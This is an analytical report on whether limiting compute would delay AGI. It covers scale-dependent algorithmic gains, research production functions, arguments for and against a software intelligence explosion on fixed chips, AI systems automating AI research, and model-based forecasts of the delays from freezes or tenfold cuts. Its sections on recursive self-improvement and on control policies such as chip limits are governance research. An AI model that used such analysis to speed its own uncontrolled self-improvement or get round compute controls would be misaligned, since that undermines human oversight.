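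A second gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between larger models and more training text. An influential 2020 paper recommended using most additional compute for larger models. In 2022, researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, and the saving grows with larger runs.

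The other changes tested helped only a little, and about equally at every scale. Their gains also overlapped. In small models, multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

All the innovations since 2012 together give an extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, for a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of training text account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain.

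Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. If a laboratory adopts one modern Transformer design and only trains it with more compute each year, its methods appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, although they haven't changed.

If the finding holds, freezing compute would also remove part of the algorithmic progress. A researcher limited to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP since 2012 would have seen efficiency double at little more than a third of the rate at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the results, reports that with compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the remaining gain comes from the Transformer. Suppose that half of the 0.30 capability units a year that leading models gain from algorithms depends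 on growing compute. A freeze would then cut their progress to about a quarter of its current pace, instead of to half.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiments used at most about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating the measured trend to about 100,000 times more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, keeping the measured result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better tuning of the LSTM at larger sizes might also have narrowed the gap.

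The study could also understate how much depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Forethought also suspects that training models to reason works poorly below a certain size, though nobody has measured this cleanly. On the other hand, one paper it cites finds that filtering the training text helps small runs and eventually harms large ones.

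A freeze on compute today would also differ from one in 2012 or 2017, because laboratories already have enough compute to benefit from the methods they know. Forethought points out that larger scales may make new kinds of improvement possible. Researchers with a large but fixed amount of compute might therefore still have a lot to discover, and past progress at small scales would be a poor guide to how much.

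These results matter for the two proposals for limiting AI development described earlier. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on algorithms, partly because MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that decline depends on larger training runs, the agreement's limit on those runs would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Plan A would then have more difficulty slowing algorithmic progress, because it lets the largest training runs grow from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>32</sup> in 2035, and larger runs would make good ideas harder to miss. For example, with today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly outperform an LSTM.

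### Progress with little extra compute

GPT-5 is the most prominent evidence against a close link between training compute and progress. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but GPT-5 probably used less. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. At the average *k*, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to match that gain by scaling up GPT-4.5. With the *k* values of the individual Llama families, the estimate ranges from 16 to roughly 100 times.

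Some of that improvement shifted the need for compute from training to use. GPT-5 can reason at length before answering, which takes more compute per answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made models much more expensive to run. A laboratory short of chips could still make the switch, but it would have to serve fewer customers or give each of them less reasoning. The comparison also leaves out the compute OpenAI used for experiments while developing GPT-5.

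Better training data may explain some of the recent gains. Epoch AI thinks it explains the latest year of progress, when training compute grew little, better than methods that depend on scale do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small training runs to compare the effect of moving from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's with the effect of moving from a 2019 collection of web pages to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. The change in data made more difference, although Patel and Han caution against concluding that design hardly mattered. A laboratory could still choose its text more carefully during a chip shortage, but synthetic data would become more expensive because an existing model has to generate it.

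Existing capabilities also get cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues report two studies in which the price of using a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold a year. Competition between providers, better hardware and more efficient ways of running the models all contributed to those declines. Excluding hardware and competition, one of the studies estimates an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of that gain to distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a larger one.

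Distillation shows why it is easier to reproduce a capability than to reach it first. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. But its developers needed BERT to copy from, and the 3 percent excludes the compute Google had already spent on BERT. Later developers also know that the goal is achievable and roughly what kind of method works, so they can avoid some of the first developer's failed attempts.

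A chip limit that stopped the leading laboratory from training a more capable model would also deprive its followers of a model to imitate. Nobody can distil AGI until someone has built it, so MIRI's 16- to 60-fold figures are a better guide to how soon other developers could match the first AGI than to when it will arrive. The slower rates measured among the leading models are more relevant to its arrival, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, even those rates would fall once compute stopped growing.

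## Does finding better algorithms itself need compute?

A limit on chips would slow the growth of training compute. If researchers also need chips to find better methods, the limit would also slow algorithmic progress, which has contributed about half of the recent gains. Researchers can think of ideas without a data centre, but they usually have to train models to learn which ideas work.

### Researchers and chips as inputs

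Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the search for better algorithms with a formula that economists also apply to other kinds of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*<sup>*φ*</sup> × *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is researchers' labour. The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If *φ* is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better. At *φ* = 0.5, for example, once algorithms are four times as good, the same effort improves them at half the earlier percentage rate.

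The effect of a chip shortage depends on *F*, which Whitfill and Wu write as

*F* = [*γ* *K*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*) *L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The weight *γ* sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about *σ* percent more compute per researcher.

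Suppose compute and labour have equal weight. At *σ* = 2, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but at *σ* = 0.5 they soon have more ideas than they can test.

| | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort after losing half the chips | 73% | 67% |
| Research effort after losing 90% of the chips | 43% | 18% |
| Researchers needed to make up for losing half the chips | 1.7 times as many | No number is enough |
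| Research effort with the original chips and unlimited researchers | Unlimited | Twice the original |

The two cases hardly differ when the staff stays the same and the number of chips is halved. They differ a lot when chips are very scarce, or when labour is very plentiful, as it would be if AI systems could do the research.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

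In a second version, they replaced the amount of experiment compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models. A test on a small model may not show whether a method works in a large one, so experiments have to grow as the largest models do. The price of a FLOP fell, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimate of *σ* was now −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

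Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates aren't affected if the true ratio was consistently higher or lower than a third. But the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

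The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu measure the price of compute, and an alternative calculation lowers it to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, although it falls on the other side of 1, the dividing line between inputs that replace each other easily and inputs that don't. They also note that if the raw amount of compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, which is a reason to doubt the first version as a whole.

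Under the second version, if a chip limit halved both experiment compute and the size of the largest training runs, a laboratory could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each would need half the compute. Its researchers could then keep improving algorithms at about the same rate, apart from the gains that appear only at larger scales. If the laboratory instead kept its largest runs at full size and cut experiments, research would slow, and hiring more people would not help.

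### How laboratories divide their chips

Experiment compute is hard to measure, as the reported figures for OpenAI show. According to Epoch AI, documents prepared for investors in September 2024 listed that year's spending as $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raises its estimate of 2024 research spending to $2 billion. It then added training and research compute together to get the $5 billion for research and development given earlier, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

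Final runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion, so most of what OpenAI counted as training must have been something else. The rest of its research and development used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it used a third as much.

This split gives laboratories some choice about what to cut in a shortage. Suppose a laboratory uses 10 percent of its research and development compute for final runs and then loses half its chips. It could keep the final runs, and so its next model, at the planned size, but it would have to cut compute by 56 percent for experiments, synthetic data and the other work that leads to later models.

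Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, and Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in the higher share that MiniMax spends on final runs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train MiniMax's own models. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also fall to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to show whether those behind the frontier need fewer experiments.

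None of these figures come from a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### The case that software can advance on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI progress could accelerate even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then find further improvements. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this feedback outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

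They illustrate the condition with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers and four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it at some point.

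Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows if it takes more. Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last, so *r* must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

Past research by humans gives some idea of *r*. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the estimates mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because compute was growing while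 the past research was done.

That range includes both outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and in the simple model software becomes infinitely good in about three and a half months. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Software still becomes eight times as good in seven months, but the next doubling takes eight months.

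Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection that research would run out of compute for experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Large numbers of automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear and analyse the data more thoroughly. They could also concentrate on methods that need few chips, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools.

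Training each new model can take months, which would also slow the feedback. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

The reply about experiments needing less compute matters most in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If experiment compute is fixed and *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires *φ* to be above 1. That would mean ideas were getting easier to find and human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. But if each improvement reduces the compute needed for experiments as much as the compute needed to run automated researchers, both inputs to *F* grow together and neither limits the other. The condition for an explosion then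 becomes *φ* + *λ* > 1 at any value of *σ*.

### The case that chips would hold research back

Reducing the compute needed for a given experiment does not help if researchers need to test ideas at the scale of frontier models. As Whitfill and Wu point out, an algorithm that doubles the effective compute of an experiment also doubles that of the largest training run. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can therefore run more tests at the scale of its older models, but no more at the scale of its next one.

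The most valuable discoveries may also come from large tests. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Eth and Davidson accept that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale, and that a fixed stock of chips would give them no new scales to explore.

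Even if automated researchers invented better algorithms, they might lack the chips to benefit from them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show this with an extreme example:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is AI capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*<sup>2</sup> until training compute grows, even if researchers keep inventing better methods. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit.

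AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes a lot, such as designing a new kind of network. On that view, AI would least speed up the research that needs the most compute for experiments.

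These arguments make an unlimited acceleration on fixed chips less likely, but they leave room for a large one. In the earlier table, unlimited labour could at most double research effort at *σ* = 0.5, but could multiply it by up to 32 at *σ* = 0.83. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value close to 0.83, and finds that unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. This modest difference in *σ* has a large effect, and the two estimates from laboratory data are much further apart, at 2.58 and about zero. Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

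### AI systems as researchers in 2026

AI systems already do some of the work of finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main evidence from the laboratories. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress.

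Even when coding gets faster, other steps still take time. Anthropic says human code review has become its bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company thinks shortages of chips and energy are unlikely to stall progress because it has seen no slowdown so far, but laboratories have been adding chips rapidly during that time.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or training compute. They multiply three quantities:

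- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at 1 because both roughly triple each year
- the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index
- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5

The product has to exceed 1, so one more index point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If the gain from Claude's help grew from nothing to fourfold in that time, each point added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but think it is getting stronger. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

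The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, the rate given as most likely in Epoch AI's analysis, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent figure would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, because laboratories are running far more AI systems in their own research, and that would raise the threshold.

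*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, another model from 2026, focuses on how quickly AI can take over tasks that only humans can do now. It explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results cannot show whether a chip limit would stop an intelligence explosion.

Automated researchers would themselves need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think that such use is still a small share of research spending. In one version of their calculation, the gain from a more capable model equals that share multiplied by roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Laboratories would then have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold.

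The number of automated researchers could still be very large. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Chips running automated researchers also can't be used for experiments.

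A chip limit would therefore reduce automated research by a larger share than human research. A laboratory that loses half its chips today keeps all its staff, and in the earlier table its research effort falls to between 67 and 73 percent of its previous level. If AI did nearly all the work, the same loss would halve both the experiments and the researchers, so research effort would fall to 50 percent however easily labour and compute can replace each other. It would fall from a much higher level, though, if automated researchers had already made progress many times faster.

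Income from AI adds a slower feedback loop. More capable models bring in more money, which laboratories can spend on chips for experiments, training and automated researchers. A tax would weaken this loop, and a binding production quota would stop it for the industry as a whole.

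## How long a delay do the models predict?

Most published estimates of how far a loss of compute would set AI back come from two models. The estimates range from about one year to about nine, depending on how deep the cut is and when it starts. The models also differ on how much AI systems can improve algorithms when chips are short.

### Linking time horizon to compute

METR, a nonprofit research organisation, tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

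They assume that the horizon, *Y*, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. They also assume that algorithms improve only through experiments:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *K*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *K* is experiment compute and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. It equals 1 − *φ* in Whitfill and Wu's research formula. The result follows in three steps.

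1. Let *ε* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of *Y* is then *ε* times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*.
2. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *K*<sup>*λ*</sup> and *A*<sup>*b*</sup> have to grow equally fast. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is therefore *λ*/*b* times that of *K*.
3. If laboratories keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *K* both grow at the rate of total research compute, *g*.

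Putting these together gives

growth rate of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*b*) × *g*

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so *ε* must have been constant too. If *ε* stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would double the time the horizon takes to double.

For example, going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026), so this would take 13.5 months. If compute growth halved today, it would take 27 months. The example is only illustrative, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

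The formula for algorithms has no term for researchers, human or automated. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because AI labour cannot speed up research if progress depends only on experiments. Their forecasts would therefore stop applying once such an explosion began.

Another version of the formula includes human researchers. This changes little, because OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But automated researchers could multiply much faster than staff. If compute were growing fourfold a year and research labour tenfold, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 28 percent under the same formula.

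### A test on two families of models

If *ε* is constant, a graph of the horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for models built with the same method, with parallel lines for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

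A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.906. An R² of 1 would mean every point lay exactly on one of a set of parallel lines. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

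The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of AI models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It checks just one of the prediction model's two main assumptions. AI models within a family share algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments.

The delay depends heavily on that second assumption. Whitfill and colleagues use the slope and METR's data to estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, and the growth of training compute fell from fivefold a year to half that rate, the horizon would grow 28 percent more slowly. The step from 16 to 167 hours would then take about 19 months instead of 27.

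### Delays on OpenAI's own spending plans

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that after 2030 spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that FLOP per dollar keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

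AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because AI systems reach any given task length later at 80 percent than at 50 percent, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The predicted delays are longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by allowing *ε* to fall as compute rises, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. The delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability then rose from two years to seven. They regard the delays in their main results as a minimum if returns diminish and a maximum if returns increase.

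The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's spending plans, not from any policy, so the effect of a tax or quota would be additional. Those plans also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Under the proportional rule, that alone would slow the horizon's growth by about a sixth.

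Some policies would delay AGI less than they seem to, because compute growth is already expected to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect this. If longer lead times were going to slow growth to one doubling a year anyway, a quota that allowed one doubling a year would cause no further delay, though it would seem to cause a long one when compared with the old trend.

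### Stopping the growth of compute

Taken literally, the proportional rule means that the horizon stops growing when compute does, but this is true only in the long run. With a fixed amount of experiment compute each year, algorithms go on improving at a falling rate:

*A<sub>t</sub>* / *A*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + *b* × *g<sub>A</sub>* × *t*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

where *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of algorithms when the freeze begins and *t* is the number of years since then. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454 for *ε*, going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 175 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold, that takes about 22 months, longer than in the earlier example because these figures reflect the slower trend up to 2025. If compute is frozen, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. That takes about 19 years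 at *b* = 0.5 and about 140 years at *b* = 1.

Such long delays depend on leaving out AI labour, which the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes. The model extends METR's trend to estimate when an AI system will reach the time horizon needed to be an Automated Coder, which could replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. The horizon needed is a guess. The model then adjusts that date for slower growth in compute and labour, for research that AI has already sped up, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

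Later stages cover research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI system with better taste makes more research progress with the same chips. The final milestone is superintelligence, which the modellers define as an AI system that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modellers say only some parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also trust the model's predictions of what happens after the Automated Coder arrives less than its prediction of when it arrives.

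With the parameter settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, an unreleased version of the model predicts the Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it predicts the Automated Coder in 2039. Progress towards the Automated Coder is then about four times slower, and getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes well over five years.

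A freeze that starts two years later causes a much shorter delay. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives about 2.2 years after that, in March 2031, instead of about 1.2 years after. Superintelligence follows after about four years. These figures come from single runs, without a range of uncertainty.

The fourfold slowdown roughly follows from the model's inputs. Based on interviews and surveys, the modellers estimate that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, while a hundred times as many coders only roughly doubles it. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold. On these figures, and allowing for slower growth in both by 2030, about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from compute.

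A freeze removes that 70 percent, but algorithmic progress doesn't slow at once, because laboratories can still run as many experiments as before. They miss only the additional experiments they would have run later. Over the first twelve years, algorithms improve at about half their normal pace on average. Training compute has also stopped growing, which removes roughly half of the remaining progress, so total progress falls to about a quarter of its normal pace. This matches the earlier estimate for a freeze if half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

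The gradual effect also explains why the starting date matters so much. Between 2027 and 2029, laboratories would add several times as much experiment compute and get closer to the milestone. By 2029 they would need only another 1.2 years of normal progress, much of which would come before the freeze had greatly slowed their research.

### Cutting compute tenfold

A government might also take away compute that laboratories already use. In a 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, compute and labour stop growing when AI reaches a certain milestone. If the laboratory also loses 90 percent of its research compute at that moment, with equal percentage cuts to training, experiments and automated researchers, progress to the next milestone is about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

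The modification was needed because such a cut reduces what a laboratory can do each year but does not take away the systems it has already trained. Many models multiply all the compute ever used for training by the current quality of algorithms. There are two ways to represent the cut in these models, and both are inaccurate. Reducing past compute tenfold would make the best existing AI system less capable. Leaving past compute alone would let each new algorithm improve old training runs without using any new compute, so the cut would slow progress by only about half or less.

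The modified version instead adds up training as it happens:

d*M*/d*t* = *A* × *C*

where *M* is the effective compute that has gone into the best model so far and *C* is now training compute per year. Suppose *M* is 100 and the laboratory adds 200 units a year. After a tenfold cut it adds 20, so the growth rate of *M* drops from 200 to 20 percent a year. It then recovers somewhat, because better algorithms make each new FLOP count for more. Eventually *M* grows at the same rate as *A*.

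How much slower is that than with the original chips? Compare two laboratories with equally capable models, one with a tenth of the other's compute and progressing *N* times more slowly. Both have reached the steady state, so each one's growth rate equals *A* × *C* / *M*. For the smaller laboratory's rate to be only *N* times lower when its compute is ten times lower, its algorithms must be 10/*N* times as good. Better algorithms are harder to improve, which slows its research by a factor of (10/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup>, on top of the fall in research effort, *k*:

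*N* = *k* × (10/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup>, and therefore *N* = (*k* × 10<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>1/(1+*b*)</sup>

If ideas don't get harder to find, *b* is zero and progress slows only by a factor of *k*. If they get harder very quickly, better algorithms can't make up for the lost chips and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With *k* = 2.5, from the survey estimate above, *N* is 4.0 at *b* = 0.5, 5.0 at *b* = 1 and 6.3 at *b* = 2. Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress.

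A cruder calculation gives nearly the same result. If research speed scales with the square root of experiment compute and the fourth root of the number of automated researchers, a tenfold cut in both would slow research by a factor of 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or 5.6. In its critique of Plan A, Forethought cites a similar rule from the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. These estimates come from overlapping groups of people with similar assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

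The sixfold figure could be too low. The modified model treats AI development as one continuous training run, but laboratories sometimes have to start from scratch, for example when they adopt a new architecture. Starting again takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

Smaller cuts have smaller effects. If the slowdown follows the same power law at every size of cut, halving research compute and then freezing it would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7 compared with a freeze alone.

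### Comparing the estimates

The table gives the main results. In the last two rows, the slowdown is relative to compute that has stopped growing, so it would be greater relative to normal growth.

| What happens to compute | Milestone | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows from about 2028 | One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| Growth slows from about 2028 | One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Old trend | 7 years later |
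| Growth slows from about 2028, with diminishing returns | One-week tasks, 50% reliability | Old trend | 7 years later |
| Growth halves today | From 16-hour to 167-hour tasks | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 |
| Growth stops at the start of 2029 | Automated Coder | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Growth stops at the start of 2029 | From Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1.33 years | About 4 years |
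| Tenfold cut two years before the Automated Coder | Later milestones | Frozen compute | About 5 times slower |
| Tenfold cut during the intelligence explosion | Later milestones | Frozen compute | About 6 times slower |

If the last two results for superintelligence can be combined, a tenfold cut would lengthen the four years under a freeze to about 24. This estimate is rough because the two calculations use different versions of the model and the limits start at different times.

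The length of the delay depends more on how fast compute grows after a cut than on the size of the cut. If laboratories lost 90 percent of their compute but then increased it fivefold a year, they would be back at their old level in about 17 months, and AI would be delayed by at most about that long. If they could not replace the lost compute, progress would stay slow for as long as the limit lasted. The tax in the earlier example is like the first case.

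Much of the remaining difference comes from how the two models treat the last steps to a milestone. Whitfill and colleagues assume that each doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, or a larger one in the version with diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Model, later doublings can get easier and AI systems can speed up research, so a late freeze causes less delay. But the model also limits how far AI labour can replace chips. Extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, however many automated coders a laboratory has.

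None of the milestones is quite AGI. The ability to do software tasks that take a month is a narrow measure, and an Automated Coder might still be poor at other kinds of work. Superintelligence is well beyond human level. The AI Futures Model includes a milestone for matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but its creators describe their modelling of the step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

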